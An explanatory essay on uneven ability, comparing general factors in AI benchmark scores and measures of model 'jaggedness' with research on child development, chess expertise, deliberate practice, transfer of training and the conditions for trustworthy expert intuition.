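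The average of the whole population is also a low standard for most jobs. If being competent in a domain means being at least one standard deviation above average, the same woman falls short in 28 per cent of domains (14 out of 50) at a loading of 0.5, and in about 1 per cent at a loading of 0.8.

These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for real people. The number 50 is arbitrary, and anyone who divides human activity more finely will count more weak domains. Real domains also have unequal loadings, and the bell curve may fit badly at the extremes. The assumption that specific parts are independent is plainly false for related skills, since a person who struggles to picture one kind of object in three dimensions probably struggles with others. Suppose the 50 domains form ten groups of five, and the domains in each group share the same specific part. At a loading of 0.5 the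 woman can still expect about two weak domains, but the chance of having at least one drops from 88 to 35 per cent, because her weak domains now come in fives. The model also leaves out people's tendency to avoid work they are bad at, so a weak area may go unnoticed until a promotion or a new job exposes it.

### One dimension in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI systems by substituting models for people and benchmarks for mental tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy as mathematical, not cognitive. A strong factor shows that some models do better than others on nearly all benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why.

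One dimension often explains more of the variance in AI scores than in human scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent. An earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found about 66 per cent.

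Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines 39 benchmarks into one score. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, its analysis of the data behind the index, found that the first component explained less of the variance, about half. The benchmarks range from graduate-level science questions to operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and this variety probably leaves more for other dimensions to explain. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores from the nearest available data, which can strengthen any pattern already in the known scores.

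Correlations between benchmarks depend at least as much on the choice of models as on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, and it is nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same one (0.79). But Epoch AI also warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025, the old models will therefore do worse than the new ones on almost every benchmark, which will make the correlations high.

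Krakauer measured the size of this effect in 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance, and 77 per cent after he removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark. He also divided the models by release date, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a decline. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance, whatever the scores.

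Other dimensions remain after the general one is removed. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds a single factor common to all the benchmarks on a public leaderboard, but scores on a broad knowledge test and a school mathematics test are also related beyond that factor, because the knowledge test includes mathematical and scientific questions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* reports up to three components larger than chance would produce.

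Krakauer found two groups of benchmarks in the variation that remained after he removed the general factor. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with short programming exercises. Most other pairs correlated negatively, and the average over all ten pairs was −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation that the general factor had concealed. That average is weak evidence because the method nearly guarantees it. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it makes each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. Five remainders with that property and similar variances must have an average correlation of about −0.25. The two groups are better supported, since they also appear when he removes only the trend over time. The correlation between arithmetic and programming is then 0.90, and between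 arithmetic and graduate science 0.47.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, which is why the analysis has "Claudiness" in its title.

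Epoch uses this result to compare two explanations of the general dimension, much as psychologists do with the human one. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce almost the same benchmark scores. Epoch treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and did not also get exceptional mathematics. In a contingent world, a high overall score is a poor predictor of performance on tasks that no developer has worked on.

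A weak area is easy to overlook in a factor analysis. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the strict single-factor model, in which everything the factor does not explain counts as measurement error. A lasting weakness at reading charts would be counted as error along with the noise, though a company that needs charts read would care about it more than about the factor. The analysis cannot detect a weakness that every AI model shares, because it compares the AI models only with one another, so finding such a weakness requires a comparison with people.

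### Measuring unevenness against people

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose such a comparison. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, define jaggedness as unevenness relative to the human pattern. For each task i, they convert the model's score xᵢ into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the human average:

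zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of human scores on the task. They clip any z-score beyond a limit C, such as 3, to that limit, so that one extreme result does not swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks:

J = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²]

where z̄ is their average. A model that is two standard deviations worse than people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations better at everything.

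One example uses a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. Human entrants in the competition average 6.24 correct answers out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. People average 64.2 per cent on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Google model | Mathematics score | z-score | Puzzle score | z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
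| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, and it is also smoother, because it improved much more on the puzzles.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, not to rate the two models. Rating them would require a principled list of tasks, because the index depends on which tasks are included. If someone added ten more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 1.99, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.83 without any change in the model. They consider several possible lists. Theories of human cognition provide ten to twenty broad abilities, a manageable number, but nobody has shown that these predict how well a model does practical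 work. A European catalogue of occupational skills is closer to practical work, but its roughly 14,000 entries are too many to test or take in.

The human baseline also makes a large difference. The mathematics scores come from entrants in a selective competition, while the puzzle scores come from a much less specialised group. If, to use invented figures, ordinary adults averaged one correct answer in the competition with a standard deviation of one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 12.2 standard deviations above them. The index would be 2.01 with clipping at 3 and 6.61 without clipping. Clipping keeps the index usable, but it also hides real differences. A model that scored 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 12 above them on another would have an index of 0, because both scores would be clipped to 3.

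Tests with a maximum score also distort the index. As models approach full marks, the index depends more on the tests than on the models. A model with perfect marks would have a z-score of 2.50 in the competition but only 1.57 on the puzzles, where the average person is already closer to full marks. Its index would be 0.47, although it had made no mistakes on either test.

People's abilities are also uneven. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and use group averages as the baseline, but a group average hides the unevenness of each person in it. In the factor model with a loading of 0.6, about one person in nine would have a gap between two domains as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and fewer than one in a hundred would have a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different human groups. Still, the size of Gemini 3 Pro's gap is not obviously inhuman.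 Its direction may be what surprises people, since few people who excel at competition mathematics are mediocre at visual puzzles. The index cannot show which of the two tasks is the weak one, so a user needs the ability profile to find out.

### When use differs from the test

Uneven ability does the most harm when people rely on an average. Suppose an AI system is right on 99 per cent of routine insurance claims and 60 per cent of disputed ones. On a test in which 90 per cent of the claims are routine, its average is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60, or 95.1 per cent. If an office handles most routine claims by other means and sends the system a mix of 20 per cent routine and 80 per cent disputed claims, the average falls to 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 60, or 67.8 per cent.

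The same change can reverse a ranking. A rival system that is right 92 per cent of the time on both kinds of claim scores lower on the test (92 against 95.1 per cent) but is far better for this office. If the office needs at least 90 per cent accuracy, the first system is good enough only while disputed claims make up less than about 23 per cent of the work.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has built two models of this problem. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans (2026) finds that a system does worse in an organisation than on a public benchmark exactly when the organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst. In the insurance example, the error rate rises by 27.3 percentage points, which is the sum of each task's change in share multiplied by its error rate (−0.7 × 1 +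 0.7 × 40). Gans recommends that providers publish scores by task category so that each organisation can apply its own weights. This would help a good deal, provided the categories are narrow enough.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans shows that an average can mislead even when users bring tasks from every part of the field. He compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge, in which the pylons are questions it can answer and the planks between them are its guesses. If spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres, an engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this discrepancy the inspection paradox. If she considers anything over 6 metres unsafe, she will make a mistake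 by relying on the engineer's figure.

In the full model, the pylons fall at random with an average density of λ per unit of distance, and the correct answer wanders unpredictably between them. The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap of average length 2/λ, because long gaps take up more room. The system's expected squared error in a gap of length X is X/6, so a user's expected squared error is 1/(3λ), twice that for a gap of average length. She gains from relying on the system for every task only if the squared error she can tolerate (q in Gans's notation) is at least that large.

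With λ = 1 and q = 0.25, the average gap suggests an error of 0.17, which she can tolerate, but she will face an error of 0.33. If a perfect answer is worth 1 to her and not using the system is worth 0, using it every time loses her 0.33 per task on average. If she could see how large the error was likely to be, and used the system only when the likely error was below 0.25, she would gain about 0.26 per task.

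The doubling depends on tasks being spread evenly along the bridge. If people mostly ask questions that resemble the training data, their tasks will fall nearer the pylons and they will meet fewer errors. A company that buys a system for specialised work may well have tasks farther from the pylons and meet more errors.

Gans also uses the bridge to explain why better models still surprise people with their failures. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and cuts the walker's average span from 6.8 to 3.4 metres. She is safer everywhere, but she still spends 80 per cent of her walk on the long spans. This assumes the builder adds pylons at the same rate everywhere. Adding one pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span instead would lower her average to 3.6 metres with half as many new pylons, but the builder would have to know where the long spans were.

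## How human competence grows one area at a time

Human abilities grow unevenly from an early age. A child may understand that rolling a ball of clay into a sausage doesn't change the amount of clay, yet believe that the sausage weighs less. A year or two later she understands that the weight stays the same too, but still thinks the sausage takes up more room. Abilities also grow unevenly in adults who take up chess, music or medicine.

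### Piaget's stages and the ball of clay

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who made these mistakes famous, thought children's reasoning develops in general stages. Until about age two, babies learn by looking, touching and moving. Between two and seven, children use words and images but judge mostly by appearances. From about seven to eleven they reason logically about real objects, and in adolescence they begin to reason about abstract and hypothetical cases. Because each stage is a way of thinking, it should affect everything a child thinks about.

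The main sign of the change at seven is conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. To test it, an adult shows a child two balls of clay, gets her to agree that they are equal, rolls one into a sausage and asks whether they are still equal. Younger children often say that the sausage has more clay because it is longer. According to Simply Psychology's *Conservation (Piaget)*, they focus on one feature at a time and cannot mentally undo the change.

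Children master conservation one property at a time. They typically grasp it for number (a row of counters that someone spreads out) at about 6. Psychology Notes HQ's *Conservation in Psychology* gives 7 or 8 as the age for mass. Weight follows at 9 or 10, and volume at 11 or 12, near the end of the stage that conservation is supposed to introduce. The tests for mass, weight and volume can all use the same ball of clay, so a child who reasons correctly about one property of an object fails to apply the same reasoning to another.

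Piaget called this unevenness horizontal décalage, from the French word for a gap or lag. He thought the reasoning was the same each time, but some properties of objects resist it more than others. To conserve mass, a child only has to notice that nobody has added or removed any clay. To conserve weight, she must also separate an object's weight from how heavy it feels, and a pancake of clay spread across her palm feels different from a ball. Piaget compared this resistance to friction in physics. The comparison describes the lag well but explains little, because the main evidence that weight resists more than mass is that children master weight later.

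Some of the failures reflect performance rather than competence. In the standard test the adult asks the same question before and after changing the shape, and a child may take the repetition as a hint that her first answer was wrong. Simply Psychology notes that younger children do better when the adult asks only once. James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson found in 1974 that children also did better when a "naughty" teddy bear disturbed the counters, apparently by accident. These changes lower the age at which children pass, but the way the test is given can't easily explain the order in which children master mass, weight and volume, since the adult asks about all three in the same way.

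### Children who beat adults at chess

Memory improves with age on almost any test, which gave psychologists another reason to think that children's minds improve across the board. Digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat in order, rises from about four at age 5 to about eight in college students. A natural explanation is that older children and adults have more room in short-term memory, which holds a few items for a few seconds.

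Michelene Chi, an American psychologist, tested this explanation in 1978 with children who knew more than adults about chess. The children were ten-year-olds who played in tournaments, as Chi (1990) recounts in *Memory development*. The adults had played at that age but had not kept it up. Both groups tried to remember positions on a chessboard and strings of digits.

| Average number recalled | Children who played in tournaments | Adults who had given up chess |
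|---|---|---|
| Chess pieces | 9.3 | 5.9 |
| Digits | 6.1 | 7.8 |

The children recalled about 58 per cent more chess pieces than the adults and 22 per cent fewer digits. If the children simply had less room in memory, they should have done worse on both tests. Chi argues that people remember chunks, which are groups of items they recognise as a unit, and that knowledge makes the chunks bigger. A five-year-old may store 9 and 6 as two items where an adult stores 96 as one. An adult who recalls eight digits might then be using no more room than a child who recalls four.

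The experiment compared skilled children with unskilled adults, so it could not show whether age still matters among people of equal skill. Later experiments that included skilled and unskilled players of both ages found little difference between children and adults who played equally well. Adults' advantage with digits is harder to explain. Chi suggests that adults know more interconnected facts about each number, such as that 9 is the square of 3 and divides into 27, which helps them remember it. But she concedes that separating the effects of capacity from those of better strategies is extremely difficult.

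A child may know the relevant facts but not in a form they can use. Chi describes a five-year-old who knew the age, sex, race and school grade of every classmate, but used none of these to organise a list of their names. The order seemed random, but Chi compared it with the seating plan and found that the child had listed the classmates by where they sat.

### Four accounts of how children develop

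Chi's result shows that knowledge of one area can outweigh age, but it does not explain where the areas come from. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard University, argues that humans begin life with some of them, in the form of a few separate systems of core knowledge for objects, other people's actions, number and space. Evidence comes from how long babies look at things, since they look longer at what is new to them. Fei Xu and Spelke showed six-month-olds many pictures of 8 dots and then a picture of 16. The babies looked longer at the new number, even though the researchers had controlled for the size of the dots and the area they covered. They did not look longer when the number changed from 8 to 12.

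Such early abilities favour Spelke's account because nobody has taught a six-month-old about number. Véronique Izard and colleagues reported in 2009 that even newborns looked longer at pictures showing as many objects as the sounds they were hearing, at least when the numbers being compared were as far apart as 4 and 12. Critics reply that a longer look shows only that a baby has noticed some difference, not that it knows anything about number. Either way, the ability is too imprecise to distinguish 8 from 12 and falls far short of arithmetic.

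Susan Carey accepts core knowledge but argues that children later build concepts it does not contain. Her best example is learning to count. A two-year-old can often recite the numbers up to ten, but if an adult asks for three toys, the child grabs a handful. She learns what "one" means, then some months later "two", and then "three". At around three and a half or four, she realises that each word in the list means one more than the word before, and from then on she can count out any number she can recite. This looks more like acquiring a new idea than gradually extending an old one.

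Carey's account also explains the late conservation of weight better than friction does. In experiments that Carol Smith, Carey and Marianne Wiser published in 1985, many young children said that a tiny piece of polystyrene weighs nothing. They seem to take weight to mean how heavy a thing feels. A child with that concept can reasonably doubt that clay weighs the same after it is reshaped, and has to replace the concept before the answer becomes obvious. But it is hard to show that a child has replaced a concept rather than just added facts to it. Chi leaves open whether restructuring is gradual or radical.

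Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, thought that specialised areas of the mind are mostly a product of development. In her view, a baby's brain begins with slight biases towards certain kinds of input, and years of handling that input make parts of the brain specialise. She supported this with studies of Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. Adults with it tend to speak well for their overall ability but are poor with numbers. Some researchers had taken this pattern as a sign of separate inborn systems, one spared and the other damaged.

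In 1999 Sarah Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues tested whether differences between adults with Williams syndrome and adults with Down's syndrome also appear in toddlers. The adults with Williams syndrome had better vocabularies than those with Down's syndrome but were worse at comparing numbers. Toddlers with Williams syndrome understood words no better than toddlers with Down's syndrome, and they were better at noticing a change in the number of objects. The adult pattern was evidently not present from the start. This is good evidence against inferring infants' abilities from adults', but weaker evidence about typical children. The groups were also small, and the toddlers' test measured where they looked, while the adults' test required a judgement.

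Psychologists who wanted to save part of Piaget's theory, such as Juan Pascual-Leone and Robbie Case, proposed that general development comes from growth in working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. This can produce uneven results, because a child can't do a task that combines three ideas until she can hold three at once. Nelson Cowan and colleagues supplied some of the best evidence in 2015, when they tested schoolchildren's and college students' memory for English letters and unfamiliar characters. Memory for both kinds of symbol improved with age, and the children's poorer knowledge of letters could not account for the difference.

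Control over attention grows as well. Three-year-olds who have been sorting cards by colour often keep doing so when asked to sort by shape, even though they can state the new rule. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging study of Piaget's conservation-of-number task* links control to conservation. The researchers scanned the brains of children aged 5 to 6 who failed the task and children aged 9 to 10 who passed it, and associated success with regions involved in number and control. But the groups were about four years apart, so the scans cannot separate the effect of understanding conservation from other brain changes over that time.

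These accounts conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Chi's findings on chess players refute only the simplest theory of general growth, in which age sets one limit for every kind of material. Working memory may limit how many ideas a child can combine, while her knowledge of a subject determines how much each idea contains. Kurt Fischer held a similar view, summarised by Bjorklund, Muir-Broaddus and Schneider in *The Role of Knowledge in the Development of Strategies*. He thought that maturation sets the highest level at which a child can work, and that she reaches it only where her surroundings give her the most support. The real disagreement is over whether babies already divide the world into areas, as Spelke thinks, or learn to do so mostly through experience, as Karmiloff-Smith thought.

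### What experts store

Adults also acquire knowledge in chunks, and the clearest evidence comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but can reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to recreate it on an empty board.

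In positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the chess master placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master had no advantage. He had done better with real positions because he recognised arrangements he had met before, not because he had a special gift for remembering where things are. He also complained of trouble with positions that looked "unreasonable".

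Chase and Simon filmed the players' hands to find the chunks. Players tended to place pieces that were related in chess terms, such as pieces that defended one another, in quick succession. A pause of more than about two seconds suggested that the player was retrieving another chunk. The researchers checked this with a task in which players could look back at the original board as often as they liked. The gaps between pieces placed after a single glance were nearly all under two seconds. If short-term memory has room for about five chunks, a master whose chunks contain four or five pieces each can remember 20 pieces or more.

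Experts keep a small advantage when the material is random, although textbooks repeated for years that they lose all of it. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest players recalled random positions better than the weakest. The exception was the 1973 experiment, which had only three players. A player rated 400 Elo points above another, who should score about 91 per cent against them, recalls about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one.

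The correction supports the theory of chunks. A random board contains a few familiar patterns by accident, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them. A player who relied only on a general understanding of the position, such as which opening it came from, would have no advantage on a random board. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, looked for the same effect in other fields, including music, programming and sport. Expertise had an average correlation of 0.41 with memory for random material, or 0.29 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished because their results were weak.

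Recent studies of other experts fit the same pattern. *Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) compared 115 experts in mathematics with 109 novices of similar age, sex and education. The experts had better short-term memory for complex mathematical material when it had a meaningful structure. They were also more creative in mathematics, but not on general tests of creativity.

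### A memory for digits

Studies of established experts cannot easily separate training from talent, since people with unusual memories may be drawn to chess. William Chase and Anders Ericsson therefore set out to create an expert. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson recalls that Steve Faloon, the student they recruited, was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. For about an hour a day, two to five days a week, a researcher read him random digits at one per second and he repeated them. The next string was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong.

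Faloon began with a span of 7 digits. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, report that on the fourth day he explained at some length that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped, and after more than 250 hours of practice over two years it was about 80. Faloon, a keen distance runner, had begun to turn groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group could not be a time, he often made it an age, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6.

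Chase and Ericsson tested his account. About two months into the training, they gave him strings that he could not easily convert into running times, and his average span fell from 15.9 to 12.7. A few days later they gave him strings made up entirely of running times, and it rose from 15.3 to 19.5. They also had him recite the alphabet for 20 seconds between hearing the digits and repeating them, which should have made him forget any digits he was remembering only by saying them to himself. He forgot little except the last group, so the rest must already have been in long-term memory.

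Running times solved only part of the problem, because he also had to recall the groups in the right order. For this he used what Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure, a set of positions he had worked out in advance and attached the groups to as he heard them. He put three or four digits in a group and up to four groups in a cluster, and arranged the clusters in order. A full cluster of four four-digit groups held 16 digits, so five would hold 80. To recall the string, he went through the positions in turn and retrieved the group stored at each one.

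The training did not enlarge his short-term memory. He never combined more than five digits in one code, and after three months of practice with digits his span for consonants was about six, which is ordinary. His competence grew more than tenfold, but only for digits. He could draw on familiar facts such as times for the mile to remember digits, but he had no similar stock of facts about strings of consonants and no practised way of using one.

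### How much practice explains

Faloon's progress persuaded Ericsson that practice could account for much of what people attribute to talent. In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violinists at a Berlin music academy how much they had practised alone since childhood. By the age of 18, the best group had averaged about 7,400 hours, the good group 5,300, and students training to be music teachers 3,400. The researchers argued that the important factor was deliberate practice, meaning work on particular weaknesses, usually with a teacher's guidance and with feedback on the results.

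*It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* quotes a 2007 claim by Ericsson and two colleagues that even the most gifted people need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training to win international competitions. The time needed depends heavily on how much rivals have trained. Faloon had the longest digit span on record after a few hundred hours because hardly anyone else had trained for it, while a violinist with that much practice is still a beginner.

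Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested Ericsson's view in 2014 by combining the results of 88 studies. They estimated that practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in the professions. A later correction changed these figures by only a point or two.

In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson objected that the 88 studies covered any activity "interpretable as deliberate practice" and did not apply the 1993 definition. He and Kyle Harwell re-analysed the studies with stricter criteria. According to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, practice then accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance, after correcting for measurement error. Stricter criteria are reasonable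 if they depend on what people did when they practised, but worthless if they depend on whether the practice worked, because practice would then explain performance by definition.

The correction for measurement error matters at least as much as the definition. People remember their childhood practice badly, and judges disagree about how well someone plays, and both problems make a correlation look weaker than it is. The usual remedy is

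corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(A × B)

where A is how consistently researchers can measure practice and B is how consistently they can measure performance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* gives the average observed correlation in music as 0.48, which means that practice explains 23 per cent of the variance. If A and B are both 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.60 and the share is 36 per cent. If A is only 0.6, the share is 48 per cent. Nobody knows A very exactly, so a good part of the dispute is about how far to trust people's memories of their childhoods.

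Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014), in *Facing facts about deliberate practice*, put the corrected share of variance explained by practice at about a third for both music and chess. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reviews five meta-analyses under different assumptions about measurement error and concludes that practice is important but in most cases explains less than half of the variance. This seems the safest reading. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* repeated the violin study, which had originally found a correlation of 0.70. Practice explained about a quarter of the variance in the new sample, compared with about half in the original.

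These percentages describe differences within a group, not how much practice a person needs, and they shrink when everyone in the group has practised a great deal. For instance, the amount of practice does not reliably separate Olympic athletes from national ones, although no Olympic athlete could have reached that level without it. The tiny figure for the professions may be partly because practice and performance are hard to measure at work, and partly because many jobs give people poor feedback on their judgements.

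A correlation also cannot show that practice caused the skill, because talented children may enjoy practising more. Miriam Mosing and colleagues examined this in 2014 with more than 10,000 Swedish twins. People who had practised music more were better at telling melodies, rhythms and pitches apart. But an identical twin who had practised more than the other was no better at this. Inherited differences therefore seem to explain much of the link between practice and a musical ear. The study did not test how well the twins could play an instrument, which is what most musicians practise for.

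### What carries over

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that comes from learning another. Psychologists call it near transfer when the two tasks have a lot in common, such as two similar memory exercises. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes far transfer as a benefit to a task that has no obvious strategy in common with the training, such as a test of abstract reasoning. The boundary between near and far transfer is vague, but transfer can fail even between similar tasks, as it did when Faloon's practice with digits did not improve his memory for consonants.

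Chess masters and professional musicians are on average more intelligent than other people, but this may be partly because clever children are more likely to take up chess and music. Schools have taught both subjects in the hope of making children cleverer. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training in children, and found small to moderate benefits for thinking skills and schoolwork, with smaller benefits in the better experiments. If one class learns chess while another carries on as usual, the chess players also get a new teacher, extra attention and the expectation of doing well. Giving the second class some other new activity removes most of these advantages and much of the apparent effect of chess.

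*Cognitive Training* goes further, combining 14 meta-analyses that cover 21,968 people and also include video games and exercise games. Near transfer occurred even after the researchers adjusted for placebo effects. Far transfer was negligible and disappeared after such adjustments. Some reviewers are a little more hopeful. *Training Willpower* covers sixteen meta-analyses of training in working memory and self-control, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. But it also counts improvement on an untrained test of mental control as far transfer, which is easier to achieve than better marks at school.

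Ordinary schooling does raise scores on intelligence tests, even though these results seem to imply that nobody can learn to think better in general. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They used three kinds of evidence, because people who stay at school longer tend to have been cleverer to begin with. Studies that allowed for earlier test scores suggested a gain of about 1.2 IQ points for each extra year of education. Studies of reforms that made pupils stay longer suggested about 2.1 points, and comparisons of children born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off suggested about 5.2.

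The reforms are the most convincing evidence, since pupils did not choose when they were born. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and districts made the change at different times. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compared the test scores of young men from these districts at the age for military service. In 2012 they estimated that an extra year at school had added 3.7 IQ points.

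Unlike a course of brain training, school takes up thousands of hours and teaches reading, arithmetic and a large vocabulary, which people use in almost everything else they learn. Schooling might therefore raise IQ scores through many small near transfers rather than by improving the general factor behind the scores. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary found support for this in 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took further tests at about 70. A model in which education influenced particular tests fitted the data better than one in which it influenced the general factor.

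A 1988 study of graduate students by Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett suggests that education helps most with new problems when it teaches a method those problems also require. They reported that two years of training in psychology greatly improved students' ability to apply statistical reasoning to everyday questions, such as whether a sample was too small or a comparison unfair. Medical students improved less. Chemistry students hardly improved, although their course was no less demanding, probably because laboratory chemistry gives them little practice with messy evidence about people.

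## Which fields teach people reliable judgement

Practice improves a person's judgement only if she can find out when she was wrong, as a weather forecaster usually can. She sees that the air pressure is falling and the wind has changed, and forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. By the following evening she knows whether it rained. If only half of the days she rates at 70 per cent turn out wet, she can give a lower figure the next time she sees the same signs. She repeats this cycle of cue, judgement, outcome, feedback and correction nearly every working day.

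Someone could learn less from thirty years on a parole board than from one year of forecasting rain, because the board gets much poorer feedback. It may wait years to learn whether a prisoner it released has reoffended, and it never learns what the prisoners it kept inside would have done if released.

### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The field must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions despite expecting to disagree, as Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions were often wrong, while Klein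 had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent.

Both conditions follow from their view that skilled intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory, as in chess. People can recognise a pattern this way only if it exists and they have encountered it before.

Environment validity is how well the available cues in a field predict outcomes, and it limits how accurate anyone's judgement can be. It is zero for the toss of a fair coin. Validity can be high even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker. A good player loses many hands, but she can learn which bets pay off more often.

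Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, investors would buy it until the price already reflected the information. An analyst may be right that a company is doing well, but the other people trading its shares have noticed too. Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that she can be good at working out what a share ought to be worth, which depends on earnings, competition and other things she can study, but she can't reliably predict how its price will change. They describe how competition has a similar effect in American football. Teams' scouts can tell better college players from worse ones, but every team pays for good scouts, so none consistently chooses better than its rivals.

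A skyscraper fire can fail to meet the second condition. An experienced commander may have seen enough house fires to sense when a floor is about to give way. Kahneman and Klein contrast this with a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding on the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. There may well be warning signs before the building collapses, but hardly anyone has fought enough such fires to learn them.

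People can make up for some missing experience by learning from others. Larrick and Feiler give the example of pilots, who practise for emergencies in flight simulators, and suggest that professionals study rare cases in detail. This works only as far as somebody already understands the emergency, since a simulator's designers can't include a warning sign they don't know about.

### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

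Even plentiful feedback can mislead people. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives people accurate and timely feedback, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or misleading. People in a wicked environment can learn to be confident in quite inaccurate judgements.

In an example from Robin Hogarth that Kahneman and Klein retell, an early twentieth-century physician often felt that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. The patients he suspected then fell ill because he had infected them. He made many predictions and soon saw them come true, but this could not show whether he had any skill, because a worthless cue would have given him the same results as a perfect one. To find out, he would have had to leave some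 of the patients he suspected untouched.

The same thing happens in a small way when someone smiles at an acquaintance, gets a smile back and concludes that the acquaintance likes him. Hogarth notes that the acquaintance might not have smiled first.

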